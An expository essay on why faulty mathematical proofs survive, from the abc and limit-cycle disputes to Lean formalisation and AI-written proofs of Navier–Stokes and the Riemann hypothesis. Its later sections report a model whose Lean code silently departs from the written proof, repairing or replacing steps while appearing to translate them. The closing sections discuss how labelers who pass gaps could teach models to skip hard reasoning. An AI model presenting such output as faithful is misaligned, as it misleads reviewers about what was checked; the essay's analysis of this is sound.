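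Specialists still disagree about Corollary 3.12 in Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, an inequality from which the conjecture is meant to follow. Mochizuki's theory uses many copies of the same mathematical objects, distinguished by labels. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix argue that one can treat matching copies as the same object, and that the inequality then no longer follows. Mochizuki replies that the labels are essential to his theory. In a passage that Brent quotes, Scholze and Stix say that small modifications will not rescue the strategy, and they acknowledge that Mochizuki disputes "whether it constitutes a gap at all".

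Mochizuki's papers were published in 2021, but this did not settle the matter, partly because he was editor-in-chief of the journal that published them. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that most of the field regards the abc conjecture as open and the theory as flawed, while a small group in Kyoto continues to develop it. Mochizuki and Stix refuse to speak to journalists. Benjamin Collas, a French mathematician in Kyoto, is organising an international research year on the wider subject in 2027 and 2028, which will include approaches that avoid the disputed theory.

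A counterexample to the abc conjecture would settle the dispute over Mochizuki's claimed proof, but nobody has found one, so Scholze and Stix have to challenge the step itself. The burden is on Mochizuki to write out the step so that other experts can follow it, and after more than a decade he has not convinced most of them.

#### Limit cycles

A less famous dispute, which has moved considerably since 2021, concerns limit cycles. These can be pictured using a wind that blows across a plane, with its speed and direction at each point given by polynomials. A drifting leaf may follow a closed loop, which mathematicians call a limit cycle if the neighbouring paths are not closed. In 1923 Henri Dulac published a proof that every such wind has only finitely many limit cycles.

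Dulac followed paths that start near a larger loop and recorded where each one returns after going around once. A path that starts at distance x from the loop returns at distance f(x), and it is closed if f(x) = x. Dulac approximated f with simple terms, such as powers of x and logarithms. If there were infinitely many limit cycles close to the loop, this approximation would have to be just x. He concluded that f(x) must then equal x exactly, so all nearby paths are closed and none is a limit cycle.

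A function can have the approximation x without being equal to x. As x approaches 0 from above, e^(−1/x) shrinks faster than any power of x, so it does not appear in an approximation of this kind. The function x + e^(−1/x) sin(1/x) therefore has the approximation x, yet it equals x only at certain points, infinitely many of them close to 0. Dulac had to exclude this pattern, and he needed a lemma proving that it never occurs in the functions arising from polynomial vector fields.

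Yulij Ilyashenko noticed the gap in Dulac's argument in 1981, after 58 years. In 1991–92 he and Jean Écalle independently published proofs that were supposed to fill it, each hundreds of pages long, according to *Quantitative theory of ordinary differential equations and tangential Hilbert 16th problem*. For the next three decades, most mathematicians considered the matter closed. *Limit cycles of planar vector fields* (2018), a set of notes on the problem, still describes Dulac's argument as right in principle but incomplete.

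In 2020, Melvin Yeung, a doctoral student, began writing a more accessible version of Ilyashenko's proof. The next year, Ilyashenko announced at a conference that the proof had a flaw. In *On the monograph "Finiteness Theorems for limit cycles"* (2024), Yeung reports that he could confirm the part that supplies Dulac's missing lemma, but then found a further mistake elsewhere. The proof also needs to show that when f(x) − x is not zero, one term dominates it close to the loop, so that it cannot keep changing sign. Ilyashenko's argument for this relies on a claim to which Yeung gives an explicit counterexample.

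Yeung's result is strong because he identifies exactly where the proof breaks. He shows that the difficulty arises even for a fairly simple family of loops, but not for a still simpler one, where Ilyashenko's argument works. When Yeung discussed his findings with him, Ilyashenko said he was preparing a new method for some of the affected cases. None of this suggests that Dulac's theorem is false, but the only result on the general problem that Yeung considers beyond question is Ilyashenko's earlier theorem on a restricted class of loops.

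Nobody has found a mistake in Écalle's proof, but Yeung writes that the community has not digested it, and he finds it hard to believe that nobody could have extracted a detailed proof from it in all this time. He conjectures that someone can work it out fully without further difficulties. Mathematicians have begun to allow for the doubt. *A note on Hilbert 16th Problem* (2024) mentions the possible gap and avoids relying on the finiteness results, while *A Maximum Modulus Theorem for functions admitting Stokes phenomena* (2024) proves the absence of nearby limit cycles for one restricted class of loops.

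A language model has now also produced a claimed repair. It is one of 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, and Xie (2026) discusses it in *What the Machine Invented*, a survey of some of the most prominent. The manuscript claims uniform bounds on the number of limit cycles, which would fill the gap if correct. No referee had reviewed any of the manuscripts when Xie wrote. This one has no formal proof, and specialists have yet to check its long argument.

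### Estimates of the error rate

Two published figures on mathematical errors give little idea of how common such cases are. In 1935 Maurice Lecat published a list of about 500 errors by 330 mathematicians, but it has no count of correct papers for comparison. In 1972 Philip Davis repeated a remark by a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, a journal that summarises published papers, that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed. The remark had no data behind it, and Greiffenhagen quotes Davis as admitting that the editor was speaking "somewhat in jest".

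The best figures on errors in published proofs come from one careful reader, the Berkeley algebraist George Bergman, who wrote 84 reviews for *Mathematical Reviews*. In *Errors in Proofs*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2019) counted the errors Bergman had reported. He found that 28 of the papers, a third of the total, contained an incorrect statement that the author believed. In 11 papers, or 13% of the total, a result was wrong. In most of the faulty papers, the stated results may well have been true. Lamport wrote the note to correct his earlier claim to audiences that a third of published papers contain incorrect *theorems*.

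If these had been a random sample of all mathematics papers, the true share with errors would probably lie between about 24% and 44%. But they all came from Bergman's specialty, and Lamport had to guess whether each mistake was a typing error or something the author believed. He classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and was somewhat reassured to count 17 errors both times. He admits, though, that he resolved a borderline case to make the second count match the first, which makes the agreement less impressive.

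Of the first 51 papers Bergman reviewed, eight had incorrect results, and two of those eight were wrong because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had found mistakes. Since a later author may trust a published lemma without checking it, one false lemma can lead to errors in several papers.

Another approach is to count the corrections that journals print, as Joseph Grcar did in a 2013 article that Lamport cites. Such a count measures how often someone finds an error, reports it and gets the correction published. Cain (2007), in *Reliable Research Literature*, complains that some editors ignore serious errors and some even obstruct corrections. His letter gives no figures, but if he is right, a field with few corrections could have careful authors or unhelpful editors.

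A count of known errors does not give the error rate, because it depends on both how many errors exist and how many readers have found. Suppose that mathematicians have published 100,000 papers and that 500 are known to be faulty. The true share of faulty papers could be 0.5% if readers had caught every one, 5% if they had caught a tenth, or 50% if they had caught one in a hundred. Lecat's list is therefore compatible with both the editor's joke and a far more optimistic view.

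Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a blog post from November 2026, reports that about 45% of the 722 papers in OpenAI's release came with code for the proof assistant Lean. It also reports that three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code, less than 1%, had since been retracted because of a sign error. But the papers had been public for only five weeks, and some are 170 to 200 pages long, so the low retraction rate is weak evidence of their quality until more people have read them.

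Famous cases are also a biased sample of the errors that people have found. Mathematicians reread proofs of celebrated theorems, write histories of them and remember who was wrong. A false step in a paper with few readers may go unnoticed, or be found only by accident, as when people writing a formal proof found a faulty lemma about divided powers. To estimate an error rate, researchers would need to draw papers at random, have experts rebuild every step, and plant some known errors to measure how many the experts miss. This would take weeks of expert work for each paper.

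### Why false proofs of true theorems last

A false theorem can give itself away. Brent describes a formula that a journal published in 2016 and that another author later used in a claimed proof of a generalised Riemann hypothesis. The formula relates a sum over all whole numbers to sums over the primes:

(1 − P(s))² = 2/ζ(s) − 1 + P(2s)

Here ζ(s) is the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n, and P(s) is the same sum over primes only. Brent rearranged the formula to isolate 2/ζ(s) and tried s = 2. 2/ζ(2) is 1.2158542, but the other side came to 1.2230397, so he could reject the formula without reading or repairing its proof.

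No such test can expose a false proof of a true theorem. Every example agrees with the theorem, and every correct deduction from it leads to another true statement. Mathematicians who use the result have no contradiction to investigate, and they usually cite it without going back to the proof. Only someone who examines the faulty step will find the mistake, and a reader who already believes the conclusion has less reason to do so. The cases with reasonably clear dates fit this explanation, although not neatly:

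| Proof | Time until someone reported the fault | Further time until a repair | Was the theorem true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamé, 1847 | Same day | 148 years | Yes |
| Kempe, 1879 | 11 years | 86 years | Yes |
| Dehn, 1910 | About 19 years | About 27 years | Yes |
| Dulac, 1923 | 58 years | Not settled | Probably |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky, 1989 | 9 years | None possible | No |
| Wiles, 1993 | Months | About a year | Yes |
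| The formula Brent tested, 2016 | About 5 years | None possible | No |

The longest delays in finding a fault all involved theorems that were true or probably true. Lamé and Wiles were also proving a true theorem, but checkers found the faults in their proofs quickly because the problem was so famous that experts examined both proofs closely. Seven cases chosen partly for their fame cannot establish that faults take longer to find when the theorem is true. A better reason to expect this is that checkers can also discover that a false theorem is wrong through its consequences, whereas they can find a fault in the proof of a true theorem only by examining the proof.

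A false proof of a true theorem does little harm to people who need only the theorem, but it can persuade everyone that the work is finished. Yeung thinks this happened with limit cycles. He writes that because two independent proofs appeared to exist, research nearly stopped and sound partial results did not get the attention they deserved.

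## What writing out every step for a computer costs and reveals

A faulty proof of a true theorem can survive for decades because few readers examine the faulty step. To formalise a proof is to translate it into a language such as Lean, in which a program checks every inference. Anyone who does this has to examine every step, and so finds out how much an ordinary proof leaves out, how much work it takes to supply the rest, and how often the missing part turns out to be wrong.

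### One step written out in full

An author can write "Clearly n² + n is even" and move on. A complete proof of the same claim in Lean could look like this:

```lean
theorem step (n : ℕ) : Even (n ^ 2 + n) := by
  have factored : n ^ 2 + n = n * (n + 1) := by ring
  rw [factored]
  rcases Nat.even_or_odd n with h | h
  · exact h.mul_right (n + 1)
  · exact (h.add_odd odd_one).mul_left n
```

The first line states the claim, and the next two replace n² + n with n(n + 1). The proof then splits into two cases. If n is even, so is any multiple of it. If n is odd, then n + 1 is the sum of two odd numbers, so n + 1 and all its multiples are even.

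The Lean text supplies six facts that the word "clearly" left out: the factorisation, that every whole number is even or odd, that an even number times any number is even, that any number times an even number is even, that 1 is odd, and that the sum of two odd numbers is even. Few readers would count the third and fourth as separate facts, but the program needs both.

Even this version takes shortcuts. The word "ring" calls a procedure that works out the algebra, and the other facts are already proved in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Mathlib holds more than 270,000 theorems in 2.2 million lines, according to de Moura's *Lean*. Lean expands all the shortcuts into elementary inferences and passes them to its kernel. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, describes the kernel as a small section of code that checks the logic for gaps.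 An author who can't yet prove a step may write "sorry" in its place, and Lean then reports the proof as incomplete.

A proof assistant's kernel only checks steps that someone has already filled in, so formalisation moves the work of filling in skipped steps from the person checking the proof to the person writing the formal text.

### The de Bruijn factor and the cost per page

The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal text divided by the length of the informal text it translates. It is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, a Dutch mathematician who started Automath, an early proof-checking project, in the late 1960s. The Lean text above has about 220 characters and "Clearly n² + n is even." has 23, so the factor is more than nine. If the informal text also includes the factorisation and the fact that one of two consecutive numbers is even, it has 81 characters and the factor drops below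 three. A high factor can therefore mean that the author skipped a lot, or only that the formal language is wordy.

De Bruijn wrote in a 1980 survey that the factor might be about 10 or 20 for very careful ordinary mathematics. He thought it mattered more that the factor stayed the same as the translators got further into a book. It probably stayed the same because a formal text can reuse its earlier lemmas, just as a textbook does. Around 2000 the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk compared several translations with their originals, after compressing both so that long names and repeated phrases would count for less, and found a factor of about four.

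These values come mostly from books that spell out their steps, such as Edmund Landau's *Foundations of Analysis*, which derives arithmetic from axioms. A research paper can cite a large theory in one line. If nobody has formalised that theory, the translator has to formalise it first, which may add far more text than the paper itself contains.

The length of the formal text is also a poor measure of the labour. Wiedijk estimated in 2008 that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a working week, and Thakker (2026), in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, uses the equivalent figure of 40 hours. Typing four pages does not take 40 hours, so most of the week presumably went on working out missing arguments and putting them into a form the program would accept.

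### What formalisers found in the gaps

Formalising a proof took so much work that only exceptional proofs were worth it. Each project could in principle have found that the theorem was false, that the theorem was true but its proof was wrong, or that the proof was only missing details.

#### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, part of which was by his student Samuel Ferguson. It had about 250 pages of text and relied on about three gigabytes of programs and data. *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees. After four years their head reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all of it, and an editor told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy".

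Hales started the Flyspeck project in 2003 to produce a formal proof instead, and estimated that it would take 20 years of one person's work. More than twenty people finished it in August 2014, following a new text of fewer than 300 pages that Hales had written for the purpose. If his estimate was about right, formalisation took more than 130 hours a page, over three times the textbook rate, although some of that time went into the computer calculations.

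The formalisers found missing detail and mistakes they could repair. Hales's argument depends on a list of graphs that describe every way a denser packing might be arranged. In 2006 Tobias Nipkow and two colleagues formally proved that the list was complete, and cut it from 5,128 graphs to 2,771. Hales and five co-authors later published a revision that lists errors in the original text, none of which invalidated the proof.

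So the theorem was true, and the referees' 99% certainty was justified. But Flyspeck does not show that every line of the 1998 proof was correct, because the new proof it checked divides up space differently.

#### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In December 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the two critics who had gone to Kyoto to question Mochizuki, asked for a formal check of a proof of his own. He and Dustin Clausen had proved a theorem about "liquid" vector spaces, which they wanted to use as a new foundation for parts of analysis. Scholze wrote that he still had "some small lingering doubts" and thought nobody else had dared to look at the details. Johan Commelin led a group that formalised the hardest part in about six months. *Nature* reported the first results in the summer of 2021 (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026), and the group had formalised the full theorem by July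 2022.

Scholze reported that the proof was right apart from slight imprecisions, one of which made him nervous for a day. The proof used an infimum, the greatest lower bound of a set of numbers, to measure certain objects, but did not account for sets that don't contain their infimum. For example, the infimum of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on is 0, but none of these numbers is 0. Small changes fixed the problem. Scholze thought an informal check would probably have missed it, and said it was just the kind of oversight he had been worried about.

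This was a gap in a sound proof of a true theorem. The project also simplified the argument, because Commelin found a more explicit construction to replace one of its more mysterious ingredients.

#### Divided powers

Formalisers working towards Fermat's Last Theorem, in a project led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London, found a worse problem involving divided powers. These are substitutes for quotients of the form xⁿ/n!, which make no sense in arithmetic modulo 2 when n is 2 or more, because n! is then even and counts as zero. Divided powers obey the rules that the quotients would obey if they existed, and number theorists have relied on them for decades in a theory called crystalline cohomology.

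In 2024 Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández were formalising the basic theory when they found that a key lemma in a 1965 paper by Norbert Roby appeared to be false. Buzzard did not doubt the theorems that relied on it, but he considered the proofs they had been following incomplete until somebody repaired them. Number theorists soon pointed him to a different proof in the literature. The theorem was true, but the flawed proof had stood for nearly sixty years in a subject with many expert users.

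Sébastien Gouëzel had a similar experience when he tried to formalise a theorem by Vladimir Shchur about hyperbolic spaces. He found a gap in the published proof, and in 2019 the two published a corrected one.

None of these projects overturned a theorem, but this is weak evidence about mathematics in general, because people formalise important, widely believed results, which are the most likely to be true. The projects are more informative about where the faults were. Scholze asked for help because he was unsure of the hardest part of his argument, but the oversight that worried him concerned a routine property of an infimum. Roby's lemma was part of the groundwork of its subject. Referees who concentrate on the difficult or surprising steps could easily miss both.

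### A research paper formalised in 17 hours

In 2026 language models began writing out proofs for computers to check, which sharply reduced the time and effort required. The clearest example concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Institute's seven prize problems is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a proof that it does not, because a smooth force can set a still fluid moving so that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. A system of about 10,000 AI agents found the argument in roughly 88 hours. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean.

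The written proof is a dense 166-page manuscript, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). At 40 hours a page, formalising it would take one person 6,640 hours, or more than three years. Seventeen hours comes to about six minutes a page. Thakker describes a fall in cost of roughly four orders of magnitude, but the times per page differ by a factor of about 390, between two and three orders of magnitude.

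Even that figure is rough. OpenAI gives the elapsed time for this stage but not the number of agents or the computing cost, so the saving in money could be much smaller or larger. The 40-hour figure also comes from undergraduate textbooks, which are easier to formalise than research papers. A more basic problem is that the comparison is valid only if the model translated the 166 pages, and in at least two places it did something else.

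### Lean code that departs from the paper

Mathematicians were confident in the result because of the Lean check, Quanta reported on the day of the announcement. In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) pointed out in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that the check justifies confidence in the theorem but not in the paper. They distinguish finding any Lean proof of a correctly translated theorem from translating a whole text so that each formal lemma and argument matches the written one. Only the second lets someone conclude that the written proof is right.

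Their simplest example is the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true because p(x) = (x + 1)(x − 1)², and neither factor is negative there. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean. At x = 0 this product is −1, while p(0) is 1. The model instead returned a valid Lean proof that used the right factorisation.

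Someone who saw only that the Lean code compiled could have concluded that the faulty proof was correct. A checker may be able to fill a gap and still misjudge the written step, by repairing it and crediting the author with the repair.

#### Lemma 8.6

Bastounis and colleagues show that the written proof in the Navier–Stokes manuscript differs from the Lean code, though they report no comparable blunder in the manuscript and do not claim that its proof is wrong. Lemma 8.6 concerns an equation Nφ = F on a torus, which can be pictured as a square whose opposite edges are joined, where N measures the rate of change in one fixed direction. The lemma states that a bound on the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 gives a bound on the derivatives of the solution φ up to order m. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs derivatives of F up to order m + 5, so it is a weaker result.

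The paper justifies its estimate in a few short sentences, which a reader can expand as follows:

1. Write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair k of whole numbers, where |k| measures the wave's frequency. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave for k has a height of at most a constant times 1/|k|^(m+4).
2. Solving the equation divides each wave by a number that can be small. By a bound from earlier in the paper, this multiplies the height by at most about |k|.
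3. Taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most about |k|^m, which leaves a constant times 1/|k|³.
4. The number of pairs with frequency near r grows in proportion to r, so the total is about the sum of r × 1/r³ = 1/r² over all r, which is finite.

The Lean proof uses a sum with a fourth power instead of the third, so it needs one more derivative. The written estimate looks sound when rebuilt this way, as long as the earlier bound holds. But a reader has to rebuild it, because the Lean code never proves that estimate.

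#### A different route to a different bound

In their second example, the Lean proof changes both the statement and the argument. The paper's inequality (10.19) bounds a term involving the pressure, as a step towards showing that two solutions must be the same. Here the paper cites a published theorem about Riesz transforms, the operators it uses to recover the pressure from the velocity. The Lean proof uses only an easier case of that theorem, and its bound has an extra quantity. Neither bound can simply replace the other. Perhaps the model avoided the cited theorem because a formal proof can't rely on a citation unless somebody has formalised the theorem behind it.

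Bastounis and colleagues explain that such differences arise because a model revises its Lean text until the program accepts it as a proof of the theorem, without any test of whether the reasoning still matches the manuscript. The model can therefore replace a hard or false step with something else. The researchers also argue that faithful translation is in general harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. Like the complexity results for filling gaps, this concerns what no method can do in every case. People can still compare a particular paper with its code, but when the researchers did so, they found the comparison delicate and very time-consuming.

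Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. It also reports Hansen's view that the Lean code probably does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, so the two sides seem to disagree very little. If there are two proofs, Lean has certified one of them, and the one in the 166-page paper still needs a referee. OpenAI describes the code in its repository as formalisations of the "results" in the paper. This is accurate if "results" means the main theorems, but a reader could easily think it includes the lemmas.

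The referee's job may even be harder than usual, because the theorem is now almost certainly true and nobody will discover a bad step in the manuscript by deriving something false from the theorem.

#### Later announcements

On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The two mathematicians had been working on related equations when OpenAI published. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Lean already played a major part in both projects in September. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize for its own result.

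OpenAI has withheld a still longer proof, of 1,147 pages. On 26 October it said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind modern particle physics, exists as a mathematical object. Proving this is part of another prize problem. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof and wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. Until then, outsiders cannot check its steps.

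### A formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a paper

The Lean code had no written proof of the Riemann hypothesis to depart from. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even whole numbers and at points with real part 1/2. If true, it would tightly limit how far the number of primes up to any point can differ from its expected value.

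On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he had proved the hypothesis, and a more general one, with Anthropic's model Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The Lean code is nearly eight times as long as Mathlib. A person who read one line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need about 24 years to read it all.

Programs needed much less time. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran two independent checkers that accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and 3 minutes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes how he compiled every file at the University of Waterloo, confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran the proof through Lean's kernel and a second kernel written independently.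 All of these checks had finished without errors by 21 November. The same day, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib announced "full confidence" in the proof.

The checkers could in theory share a fault. But different people wrote them in different programming languages, and two have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

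A more ordinary danger is that the code proves a different statement from the intended one. James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99% sure of the result before the checks were complete, but warned that one has to make sure Lean "is proving the thing that you want it to be proving", according to a news report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. People can check this by reading only the final statements and the definitions behind them, rather than all 17 million lines. Rubinstein's verification site gives the five theorems exactly as they appear in Lean and explains why they express the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation. Software also confirmed that the first theorem matches the version already in Mathlib.

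#### How much of the code was missing detail

The argument needed far fewer than 17 million lines. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. A more readable edition has about 300,000. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted the compact edition the next day. The great majority of the first version was therefore repetition and detours, and removing them took no more than five days.

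The de Bruijn factor, the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the informal one, can't be calculated here because there is no complete informal proof. Even where one exists, a factor calculated from model-written code may reflect the model's habits more than the steps the author skipped. Older measurements were based on code written by people, who had good reason to be brief because they had to type every line.

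### Certifying a theorem, certifying a text, and understanding it

A formal proof can achieve three things, which people often treat as one:

| Result | Is the theorem certified? | Is the written proof certified? | Do people understand the proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | Yes, in 2014 | Not the 1998 text, since the team worked from a new one | The plan, but not every computed case |
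| Liquid vector spaces | Yes, in 2022 | Largely, after small corrections | Yes, better than before |
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | Yes | No | Very little so far |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | No complete one exists | Not yet |

A mathematician who only wants to use a theorem needs to know that it is true. A Lean proof is far stronger evidence of this than a referee's report, because software checks every inference and anyone can run the check again.

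To certify a written proof, somebody also has to show that the formal steps match the written ones. People who formalised proofs by hand usually worked closely from a text and argued over its unclear passages, so they learned a good deal about whether it was right. A model working alone can produce the formal proof without anyone learning this. The Lean code that accompanies many of the manuscripts OpenAI released in October is strong evidence for the papers' theorems, provided that the formal statements match them. Each written argument still needs checking.

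A person can check a proof without understanding it. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) says that he checked every formal proof in OpenAI's October release for consistency and did not claim to understand any of them. He also quotes Buzzard on the Riemann hypothesis: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, told NPR that the Navier–Stokes paper "is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field.

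Some mathematicians object to publishing a proof in this state. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. On the same day as Alpöge, Conrad's former student Alessandro Masullo released a draft of some 900 pages that attacks the Riemann hypothesis by another route and without AI. Conrad considers it credible and free of major gaps, though Masullo says it is not fit for submission. The draft has the opposite problem from Alpöge's proof, because Masullo presumably knows why each step should hold but nobody has certified the steps.

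The Clay Institute has not decided whether Alpöge's proof qualifies for its prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (December 2026). The institute's president, Martin Bridson, points out that the rules predate AI.

Mathematicians have started to translate the Lean proof into prose. Rubinstein's guide, written with the help of three AI models, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen statements. It does not prove any of the thirteen outright, and it takes some of what it needs from the Lean code. The guide therefore has gaps, although the formal proof is complete. Bastounis and colleagues warn that translating from Lean into prose raises the same difficulty as translating into Lean, because somebody has to show that the written argument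 matches the formal one.

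## Whether human labelers pass gaps in model-written reasoning

Most model-written reasoning comes without a formal proof, so developers have paid people to label its steps. A labeler who cannot fill a gap may approve the step because nothing in it looks wrong. If that happens often, a model trained on the labels could learn to skip the hard parts of an argument.

This hypothesis claims both that the labeler could not supply the missing argument and that they approved the step anyway. A labeler who is stuck can instead reject the step, which leads to a different kind of mistake. The table shows how three labelers would judge the first section's two opening sentences, assuming that authors may leave out obvious reasons.

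| Labeler | "Clearly n² + n is even" | "Clearly n² + n + 41 is prime for every n" |
|---|---|---|
| Can work out whether the step holds | Approves | Rejects |
| Cannot, and approves whatever does not look wrong | Approves | Approves |
| Cannot, and rejects whatever they can't verify | Rejects | Rejects |

A test would need both sound and false steps, because sound steps alone would not distinguish the first labeler from the second, and false steps alone would not distinguish the first from the third. Researchers could plant both kinds in a solution, at several levels of difficulty, and see which ones labelers approve. They could also ask labelers to write out the missing argument for steps they had approved, or compare stronger and weaker labelers on the same steps. The labeling projects below were meant to train or test models, so their evidence on the hypothesis is indirect.

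### What OpenAI told its labelers

The best-documented project is PRM800K, a set of 800,000 step labels that Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected for their 2023 paper. About 95% of the labels come from the second of two phases. A personal blog, xlinker1, reproduces the instructions for that phase, which had labelers rate each step as Great, Okay, Bad or Unsure.

A step rated Great had to be correct, useful, and verifiable in about 30 seconds, or somewhat longer if the labeler was rusty in the subject. Labelers could use a calculator or look up a theorem with a quick search. If they felt they needed pencil and paper, OpenAI wanted them to mark the step Bad, because the model had not explained it well enough. Okay was for steps that were correct and verifiable but added nothing. Labelers were to use Unsure sparingly, and only for cases the instructions did not cover.

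The paper's appendix defines a neutral step as one that is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and every other step is negative. So a step that makes a large leap is negative even if the claim it reaches is true.

A labeler who followed these rules would behave like the third labeler in the table and reject steps they could not verify. The hypothesis can therefore hold only for labelers who ignored the rule or wrongly believed they had verified a step. For example, a labeler with a calculator could try five values of n in n² + n + 41, get a prime each time and see no need to check further on paper. Some of the mathematicians in Weber's reading study accepted claims on this kind of evidence.

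The instructions also include an example of a gap. To solve x² + x = 0, a model rewrites the equation as x(x + 1) = 0, divides by x on the assumption that x is not 0 to get x + 1 = 0, and answers x = −1. The instructions rate the first step good, the second good or okay, and the answer bad because it omits the case x = 0. In a similar example, a proof that states that −1 is an integer and ends there is bad, but adding a sentence that says 0 is also an integer makes the whole proof good.

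In this example, OpenAI asked labelers to reject an argument with a true conclusion because it was missing a case. But anyone who can solve the equation can supply that case, so the example does not show labelers what to do about a missing case they would not have thought of themselves. The example also puts the "bad" label on the last line, although the argument dropped the case one line earlier.

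Other features of the task may have encouraged approval. One heading in the instructions is "Focus on substance, not nitpicks", and a labeler could have taken a missing reason for a nitpick. According to xlinker1, a labeler who found an error also had to rate how far the solution had got, comment on several model-written explanations of the error, write their own if none was right, and rate possible next steps. A labeler who approved a step did not have to explain anything. "Hard to verify" was an acceptable reason for a Bad rating, but someone with only a vague suspicion may have found it easier to move on.

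### Screening labelers and discarding labels

Before the second phase, Lightman and colleagues marked the steps that one could reasonably call incorrect in 30 test questions, then had every labeler label the same questions. They admitted only labelers who agreed with their markings at least 75% of the time. They then mixed another 10 to 20 control problems into each of ten rounds of labeling, removed labelers whose work got too much worse, and prepared teaching material from common mistakes.

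This is a form of planting errors, but an overall score does not show which errors a labeler misses. If the researchers counted agreement by question, a labeler could get seven of the 30 wrong and still pass. If five of the questions required spotting a skipped argument, a labeler who missed all five but caught nearly every arithmetic slip would have qualified.

Arithmetic mistakes are much easier to catch. In a sample record that OpenAI published with the data, the model claims that 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴, but the product is 320,000. A labeler with a calculator can reject this in a few seconds. The full record has seven step labels and took 278 seconds, or about 40 seconds per label. OpenAI chose it as an illustration, so it may not be typical.

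The published records could allow a better test. They include a code for each labeler, the time spent on each solution, and a flag for the control problems, which every labeler in a round received. Someone could select the control problems where the first error is a skipped argument and check whether labelers who did well on the other problems also did better on these. This would compare labelers of different skill on the same gaps, but it would not show whether labelers who approved a sound step could have justified it.

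Labelers came closer to supplying missing arguments in the first phase, when they could write their own step if they had rejected every one the model proposed. But these steps replaced rejected ones, so they provide no evidence about the steps labelers approved.

Estimates of how well labelers cope with gaps should use the raw data. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 labels but trained on only about 800,000, discarding those used for quality control and those from tasks that a labeler could not complete. The paper does not report how much of the discarded 26% each reason accounts for. OpenAI's records have a "give up" outcome for labelers who got stuck because a problem was taking too long or the instructions were unclear. Some of these labelers probably gave up at a step they could not judge, so the filtered data make labelers look more capable than they were.

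#### The help that a final answer gives

Lightman and colleagues showed labelers the correct final answer but not a worked solution, to avoid biasing them towards one route. In the second phase, the researchers mostly chose solutions that their reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Only 13% of the solutions from that phase ended in the correct answer.

A labeler who passed a false step would therefore usually have seen a wrong answer a few lines later and known that they had missed something. People checking a proof don't get this warning, because the statement to be proved is on the page from the start. Labelers don't get it either when a step is true but its reason is left out, because the solution can still end in the right answer. So even a low error rate on PRM800K would not show that the same people could check proofs.

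### Rules that allow gaps

Other projects told annotators to pass some of the steps that OpenAI wanted labelers to reject. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), published about six months before the PRM800K paper, Uesato and colleagues concluded that feedback on final answers is enough when only the answer matters, and that feedback on steps helps when the reasoning itself has to be right. According to *AutoPRM* (2024), Uesato's team defined a significant error as a step where the reasoning is incorrect, or after which the correct solution can't be reached without revising that step.

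A true claim with no support may fit neither half of this definition. An annotator who approves such a claim has followed the rule, whether or not they could have supplied the reason, so these approvals are poor evidence for the hypothesis.

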